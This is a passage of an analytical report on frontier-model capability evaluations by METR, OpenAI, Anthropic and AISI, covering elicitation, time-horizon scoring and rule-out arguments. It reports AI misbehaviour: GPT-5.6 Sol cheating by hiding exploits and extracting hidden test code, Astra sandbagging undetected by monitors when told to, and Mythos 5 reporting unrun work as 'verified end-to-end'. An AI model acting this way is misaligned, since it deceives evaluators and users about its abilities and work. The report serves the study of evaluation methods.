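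METR tentatively concluded that basic training for agency matters a great deal, and that large gains are hard to get once a developer has done it well. The large gain from the Naptime scaffold is a reason not to rely on that conclusion. METR's tasks were mostly general ones, and it noted that there might be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks that OpenAI had not optimised for. It also lacked access to the weights. An average gain of eight points across mixed tasks is therefore a poor guide to the margin for any one dangerous ability.

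### Caveats and checks

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, or tested whether the classes of failure are natural groups that respond to elicitation as predicted. METR's overview of the same resources, which it labelled version 0.1, lists errors in both directions. The score will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. It will be too low if they treat spurious failures as real, or if the model has an easily fixed weakness that never shows up as a specific mistake. A technique that improves the model's reasoning in general could fix such a weakness, but reading transcripts would not reveal it.

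Several checks make it harder to misuse the method. Evaluators write down why each run failed, so that an outsider can read the transcripts and dispute the classification. They may not exclude or repeat runs to lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop after such changes as evidence of gaming. METR is also strict about removing successes. Evaluators need specific evidence that the model memorised a task before they exclude it. They may alter and rerun a task that seems too easy only if it has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that it is easier than first measured.

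METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, or on a password-locked model, which hides its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can then check this by trying to improve it. METR accepts that a team trying a hundred strategies might find one that works within a week. If a developer's own team can't make large gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort.

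### A case where the scoring choices hardly mattered

By 2025, METR had moved to a different measure, the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model tasks that skilled people have completed, fits a curve to the success rates, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated that length at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

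METR then looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Under the 2024 guidelines, failures on these tasks would count as spurious, and evaluators should repair them. METR kept the tasks in its headline figure and calculated a second figure of 3 hours 28 minutes without them. It called this procedure highly biased because it had examined only failures, but that bias raises the estimate, as a conservative bound requires.

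A second problem was cheating, or reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14, which they scored as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have given an estimate of about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing that and removing the seven faulty tasks would have given 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR judged the risk low whichever of these figures it used. It had projected the trend forward six months under pessimistic assumptions and got a ceiling of 20 hours, while the interval for the most generous figure went up to only 17.4 hours. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the two dangers it was studying: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can survive and acquire resources without human help.

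The conclusion also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. The first statement matters because repairing a model's visible mistakes may not remove sandbagging.

To check that the test could register higher scores, METR scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. This is the oracle selection described earlier, because METR picked the best result for each task after seeing them all. METR did not think anyone could build an agent that came close to this level with only one attempt per task. The hypothetical agent's horizon is roughly the longest the test could measure, and by the following summer the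 test needed to measure longer ones.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three scores for one model

METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices because few tasks were left that the best models failed. Correcting one statistical mistake had just lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Three months later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

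| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating runs as successes multiplied Codex-Max's horizon by about 1.4 and Sol's by at least 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that with a horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

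The 11.3 hours can't be used as a ceiling when arguing that Sol is unable to do something. When Sol cheated, METR learned that it had taken a shortcut, but not whether it would have solved the task if the shortcut had been unavailable. An evaluator who scores the run as a failure assumes that it would not have. To set a conservative upper bound, the evaluator has to assume that it would have, which gives over 270 hours. But METR considers that figure well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, so the test effectively puts no upper limit on Sol's ability.

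A claim of ability requires the opposite assumption. Someone who wants to show that Sol can do long tasks should count only the runs in which it succeeded within the rules, which gives 11.3 hours. A careful claim would use the bottom of the interval, five hours.

The middle figure is the least useful of the three. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on extrapolation. Its interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve otherwise, discarding those runs also removed probable failures and inflated the estimate.

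Success by cheating resembles success with oracle help. The model could find the expected answer only because the people who built the test had written it into the source code, and somebody with an unsolved problem would have no such file. Cyberattacks are an exception, because finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment is itself part of the dangerous ability. A developer who argues that a model can't break into computers should treat those exploits as evidence against the argument, even though they don't count as legitimate successes on the software tasks.

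METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That reasoning is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's own data and on progress staying close to the past trend. It is much weaker evidence of inability than a failed test would have been.

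The 2024 guidelines point to a better remedy for at least some of these runs. If a bug makes the task differ from its written specification, evaluators may fix the bug and run the task again. They could then observe what the model does instead of assuming what it could have done. A rerun would take more time, and a model that found one loophole might find another. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer prohibitions might help.

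### Measuring the effect instead

METR's later evaluations relied less on a single horizon. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

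In November, METR published a study of that acceleration, based on much deeper access to the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Such a study avoids the problem of elicitation, because Anthropic's staff already have strong reasons to get the most out of the models. But it measures what happens now, and doesn't establish an upper limit on what the same models could do with better methods.

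It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't assess that evidence themselves. In the Codex-Max report, by contrast, readers could compare the horizon with and without the 14 cheating runs and judge how much the choice mattered.

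METR has meanwhile been rebuilding its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results later that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

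When humans grade the work, a model can't take one of Sol's shortcuts, extracting the hidden test suite, because there isn't one. Human grading also makes failures harder to classify. An attentive person without expertise can see that a model refused or stopped early, but may not be able to tell whether a useless research proposal comes from poor judgement or from a habit that a few examples of good proposals would correct.

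## OpenAI: a model fine-tuned for harm, and a threshold that could not be ruled out

Attackers can retrain a model whose weights are public, so testing the released version, with its refusals intact, reveals little about what they could turn it into. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers then checked whether the model had reached the level of danger that OpenAI calls High.

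In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its reasoning model o3 to be below High in both fields, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison. If the tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, they could argue that it was below High too.

### Building the dangerous version

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at general science questions.

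For biology, OpenAI continued the training with a web browser and a mixture of public data, private question sets (including one built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific), and data from the training of its Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

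For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, using a terminal with standard attack tools and a browser. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges for the final test. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together.

The biology tests compared the tuned model with scientists who had PhDs and laboratory experience.

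| Test | Task | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain stages in the creation of a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that people rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix the error in a published protocol | 54%; median 42% | Below both |
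| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

Wallace and colleagues report that the tuned model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and trailed it on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four further tests, where the two models scored about the same on average.

In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The tuned model's gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and the model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

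The conclusion depends on o3 being below High, which was a close call in biology. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, noted that o3 beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and missed only the one on ProtocolQA. That test therefore carried unusual weight, and METR urged OpenAI to fine-tune on data that resembled it more closely. The protocols with inserted errors matter because they trained the model on the skill that ProtocolQA tests, and the tuned model still fell short. This is the strongest single piece of evidence in the study.

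### What an attacker could copy

An attacker could copy much of this help. People had already published versions of other open models with the refusals removed, anyone can connect a model to a browser, and some of the biology data is public. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, which a state could have but a lone amateur would not.

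Few outsiders could copy the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models, or the private question sets. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has, which helps make the result an upper bound on what a novice could gain.

But this exclusive help may have added little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. An attacker with far fewer resources might therefore get most of the same benefit, so OpenAI's advantages may provide a smaller safety margin than they seem to.

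Neither change helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on those tests. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, underusing hints and giving up on promising approaches. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, at least some of these would count as spurious failures, which evaluators should fix before trusting the score. Wallace and colleagues reply that the model had already been trained extensively in such general skills, so it isn't surprising that more cyber training failed to help.

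That explains the small gain, but it doesn't show that the model could do no better. The agent software was simple, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate programs, with one agent delegating to others, did better. Most attackers could not match the training used in the cyber test, but many could write better agent software, so it is doubtful that the test met the dominance condition.

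### Who can recognise a success?

OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. An attacker could also tell which attempts succeeded, because a player who submits the secret string learns at once whether it is right, and someone attacking their own copy of a program can see whether the exploit worked.

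Wallace and colleagues also estimated what many more attempts would achieve, by fitting this curve to the scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only ten independent ones. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. Wallace and colleagues thought that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on its own computers, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live network. A claim that the model lacks an ability, based on 12 attempts, therefore doesn't cover a well-resourced group working on its own computers.

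OpenAI also tried having the model propose several actions at each step and pick one itself. Separately, it fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an unreleased precursor of o3. None of the methods it tried added more than four percentage points.

In biology, where a novice can't easily pick out the right answer, Wallace and colleagues used majority voting, which any user could copy. It didn't improve the scores.

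OpenAI tested extra help directly in the cyber ranges by running each scenario in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. No model solved any scenario unaided, but accounts of the hinted runs differ. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero "unless they were given hints", whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model solved a scenario even with hints. The models failed despite having a plan only if the model card's account is correct.

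The zeros are also less precise than they look. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If those were 30 independent attempts at one scenario, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a user with 12 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. The model's success rate is unlikely to be that high on all five scenarios, but it could be on any one of them.

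### Reviewers, and attackers who come later

OpenAI later explained that it had asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the fine-tuning because fine-tuning took so many resources. As a result, nobody independent has reproduced the result. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It turned down a request to apply stronger best-of-N scaffolding to all the tests because it expected little gain.

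METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The exception was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether that was enough to keep it below High.

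OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which a malicious user could then use for free.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability. Their training sets were fairly small and had no examples of real attacks on unknown flaws. They also did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They doubted that attackers would get quick gains from more biology text, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on twice as much of it. That comparison is some evidence for their view, but training the model on the filtered documents would be a stronger test.

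OpenAI's original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The adversary's assumed budget of several million dollars might therefore have paid for a lot of additional pre-training, if they had the skill to do it.

The study is best read as an estimate of what a strong team could get from gpt-oss in mid-2025 with reinforcement learning and simple tools. It makes no explicit allowance for later methods, although the weights will still be available when those methods arrive. OpenAI wrote in the model card that its capture-the-flag scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", which makes it hard to justify using them as an upper bound.

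The second justification for the release was that gpt-oss added little to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This justification should also hold up better over time than the first, because later attackers can choose newer models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations, and the gap in cyber ability then narrowed. But Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk, because a long series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

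### When OpenAI could not rule the ability out

For gpt-oss, OpenAI concluded that a dangerous ability was absent. With some of its other models it has acted before settling the question. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and, in February 2026, treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. These were precautionary designations: OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. (Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.)

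In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agentic work for risky actions.

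If a developer acts only after tests have demonstrated an ability, a weak test makes release easier because it finds nothing. This wording instead calls for action whenever the developer can't rule the ability out, so a weak test counts against release. The company then needs good evidence of inability before it can relax its precautions, which is how safety cases are supposed to work. But OpenAI did not start from this presumption with every model. It had assessed the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, and it raised the question about Astra only after strong results had come in.

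Ruling the ability out would also have been hard, because there were few tests left that Astra might fail. OpenAI had retired its older capture-the-flag set because recent models scored too well on it, and Astra got a perfect score on *ExploitBench* even at the lowest reasoning effort tried. But that benchmark supplies each flaw and its patch, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model can find unknown flaws by itself.

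OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives an example of how memory may have raised the score. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from the following year, and used that one to take control.

On 18 August, OpenAI was still calling its evidence preliminary. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, which it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026). The most relevant new evidence came from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages, and ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. Astra did this without a flaw description or a patch, so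 these results support a claim of ability in a way that the *ExploitBench* score could not.

An outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It covers 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's own browser case, the sandbox was switched off in the test configuration.

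OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, and they may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The threshold refers to many hardened systems, but OpenAI has described full attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so the designation involved some extrapolation. That is reasonable when a mistake would lead to some unnecessary caution, but it would be a weak basis for a precise claim about what Astra can break into. After the decision, OpenAI could no longer base its cybersecurity safety case on what Astra was unable to do, and it defended the release by pointing to refusals, monitoring and limits on access.

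### The same model in biology

OpenAI also tested whether Astra was Critical in biology, and there it relied on evidence that the model failed even with extra help. In one test, the model received 5,000 labelled examples and had to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. It scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. In another, it received laboratory results for about half the mutations of a human protein and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on two other tests. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of the model on three of the four tests, and that version fell short too.

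Someone working on an unstudied virus or protein would first have to produce such data in a laboratory, so these failures are more informative than unaided ones. But OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on evaluations, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This limits how much reassurance low scores can give, although it is not evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests.

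A test that OpenAI has since retired shows that a low score can be misleading. Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't told this, and it scored 0.0%. If it had known, it could have guessed at random and been right about 20% of the time, so the score of zero can't reflect biological knowledge alone. Some interim versions of the model did work out that there was only one, from a variable name that contained the phrase "single_true".

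### An accidental head start

In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. It had expected no model released that year to get through the network. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI tested the OpenAI models without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards the results as a minimum.

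Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Their success is therefore evidence of what they can do after a break-in, but does not show whether they could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failure is stronger evidence of inability than a failure under the intended setup would have been. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

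## Anthropic: how system cards rule dangerous abilities out

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, in which it states which dangerous abilities it believes the model lacks. In 2024, it supported these claims mainly with tests that the model had failed. By 2026, its models were passing most such tests, and the company relied much more on the judgement of its staff and outside experts.

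### Claude 3: easier tasks and substantial hints

In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* placed the company's new models at AI Safety Level 2 on the scale that determines its safeguards. To show that level 3 did not apply, testers used a version of the largest model, Opus, that refused less often. They ran several rounds of tests, each time improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities.

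In the autonomy tests, Opus had whatever tools each of the five tasks required. One task was to plant a hidden backdoor in a language model. The warning threshold was passing at least half the tasks, where passing meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. Opus failed at least three of the five.

Some of those failures were on tasks the testers had deliberately made easier. For the backdoor task, they supplied a machine with graphics processors already attached and let Opus train a smaller model. Anthropic treated failure on these easier versions as ruling out success on the full tasks. Opus passed one simplified task, which was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys. Because Opus did not have to register a misleading web address or set the service up there, passing did not show whether it could complete the full task.

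The testers sometimes stopped before ten attempts if Opus was making no progress. Even ten failures would have been weak evidence, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time. The transcripts therefore mattered more than the number of failures.

In cybersecurity, the threshold was one success in five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert task. Expert advisers also had to see a security researcher's intuition in the transcripts. Opus scored 30% on one flaw-finding task. The advisers discounted this result because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed the attacker had already reached the difficult last step.

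The evidence that Opus lacked the ability came from the runs without hints, in which it made no meaningful progress. Anthropic conceded that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of these failures. With detailed hints about the structure of an exploit, the model often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work. A skilled user who could supply both the hints and the corrections might have got much further with the model than it got without hints.

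Opus also did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some biological design tests, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had not drawn out the model's full abilities. Anthropic had set its thresholds with some margin for this problem.

### Claude Opus 4: one level left open, the next ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards before establishing that the model needed them. For weapons, level 3 covers significant help to people with basic technical training, and level 4 covers substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources.

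Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) distinguishes rule-out tests, where failure shows that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, where success shows that it has crossed one. The company tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones, and gave its decision-makers the scores that any snapshot achieved. This was conservative, since no user would have access to every snapshot. The testers also supplied search and biology tools and rewrote prompts after studying failures, but the card describes no fine-tuning on dangerous tasks of the kind OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

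| Level 3 biology test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2, pass@5 | Same | 0.72 |
| Questions about bioweapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above, as was the previous model |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
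| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four |
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable | 2.53 times |

On most rows, the model stayed below the level of concern. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These results did not prove that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic decided that it could not clearly rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model. In the human trial, for example, Anthropic considered a result just inside the acceptable range too close to the limit to rule the danger out.

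Anthropic's decision on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was less convincing. The model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks. Both scores were below the rule-in mark, as Anthropic noted, but under its own rule only a score below 0.50 rules the ability out, and scores in between call for further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out level 3, with support from Deloitte's assessment and a human trial that used an earlier and probably less capable snapshot.

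### The best answer or the average one

Part of the evidence against level 4 came from SecureBio's questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, 0.41. Anthropic called this weak evidence against a large advance. When the testers kept the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. They preferred the average score because an adversary could not check which answers were right.

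That argument applies to a novice, but level 4 concerns state programmes, which can employ biologists and run laboratories. Such a team might narrow 30 proposals to a few worth trying, so its results could fall between 0.45 and 0.81. Anthropic gave no best-of-30 figure for Sonnet 3.7, so we can't tell whether the best answers improved much more than the average.

The other biology evidence was also mixed. Anthropic's models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational tasks with specialist software. One outside expert spent two days with helpful-only snapshots and thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give other experts a seriously worrying amount of help.

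Average scores are harder to defend in AI research, because a program's speed is easy to measure and a company could generate several programs and keep the fastest. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to speed up the training of a small language model and set the threshold at a fourfold speedup, the level of an expert. The model's average speedup was 2.99 times, below the threshold, but its best run was more than four times faster.

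On another set of research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 against a threshold of 0.6, while the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.44. Anthropic suggested that the older model did better because the prompts had been tuned mainly for it. Better prompts would have had to raise Opus 4's score by about 70% to reach the threshold, so ruling out the ability still looks plausible. None of the four staff members surveyed thought that Opus 4 could fully replace a junior researcher.

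Anthropic gave Opus 4 the most help in cybersecurity. It reported pass@30 scores and also tested the model on three simulated networks with attack software that experts at Carnegie Mellon University had helped develop. Opus 4 generally did better on these networks than its predecessor. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so it judged the results as a whole when it concluded that the model posed no catastrophic cyber risk.

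### Running out of tests to fail

Some of the research tests could no longer rule anything out by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the model's system card, reports that an experimental scaffold achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a 100-fold threshold. It adds that the case that the model had not reached level 4 autonomy then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model at level 3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down.

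The same problem arose in biology in June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair treats the model as able to help with known weapons. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether the model could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models.

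The testers used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the tests on known weapons. They ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final Mythos 5 because refusals were not a problem there. They did not compare the two versions directly. A helpful-only version isn't always stronger. In 2025, the final version of Opus 4 outscored its helpful-only version on a virology task.

In one of the novel-weapon tests, the model received RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones to score as high as possible. It had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and Anthropic sampled eight attempts. Anthropic compared the results with two marks from 57 skilled human participants. The lower mark was their 75th percentile, and the higher was the best participant's score. On average, Mythos 5 passed the lower mark in both prediction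 and design, and one of its designs beat the best human's.

In a second condition, Anthropic added oracle help by giving Mythos 5 eight reports by an earlier model, along with their scores. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, but Anthropic also extended the time limit to 24 hours and doubled the token allowance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the graded reports. A well-resourced team with a laboratory could produce such feedback itself, so this condition is fairly realistic for the actor Anthropic had in mind.

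The other test asked which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly. Mythos 5 had no labelled examples, whereas OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 for a similar task. Anthropic set the bar at the performance of a simple application of ESM-2, a public model trained on proteins. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had beaten it without access to ESM-2.

Several older models scored lower when the testers gave them public data on a different type of the virus than when they relied on reasoning alone, while Mythos 5's score stayed about the same. Gemini's score also dropped with coaching in *ExploitBench*.

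### Useful to experts, but below the threshold

Anthropic says both tests measure abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing biological agents. Failing them would have been evidence that Mythos 5 could not design such agents, but it did well on both. Anthropic therefore bases its rule-out on what experts saw when they worked with the model. It rarely produced ideas they considered new, favoured complicated designs, and continued with plans after noticing flaws in them.

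The experts also supplied much of the opposing evidence. Several said the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. In an exercise on a crop disease, three teams of general biologists and three teams of specialists all had the model, and two of the generalist teams outperformed every specialist team.

Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This doesn't contradict the rule-out, because a model can make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without replacing anyone on it. But it means the conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic words its threshold. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a recent revision made the threshold strictly harder to cross by requiring a model to substitute for world-leading specialists rather than significantly help attackers. Given Anthropic's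 description of Mythos 5, it would have been much harder to show that the model fell below the old threshold.

Anthropic gives two further reasons for discounting the strong scores. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and getting the best out of them usually takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts. The first reason is fair, though it sets no upper limit on performance in real work. The second is weak for this threat, since a well-resourced team could have all three. Anthropic also expects better software and prompts to reduce some of the model's faults, including invented citations and a tendency to lose track of constraints, so the rule-out needs a margin for such improvements.

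Besides relying on the models' inability, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology and limited access to Mythos 5's biological abilities to approved users. It acknowledged that a determined attempt by a highly capable state might still have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

### Mistakes at work as evidence

Anthropic no longer relied on automated tasks to assess AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It argued that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

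For the first claim, it drew on extensive internal use and a sample of 886 everyday tasks. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, the model told a colleague that a workflow was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the workflow failed immediately.

Everyday use is a realistic test, but the examples are weaker as evidence of what the model cannot do. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, the untested workflow might count as a spurious failure, because software that made the model run its work before reporting success might prevent many such errors. Poor research judgement would be harder to fix, but Anthropic chose examples that focus on engineering.

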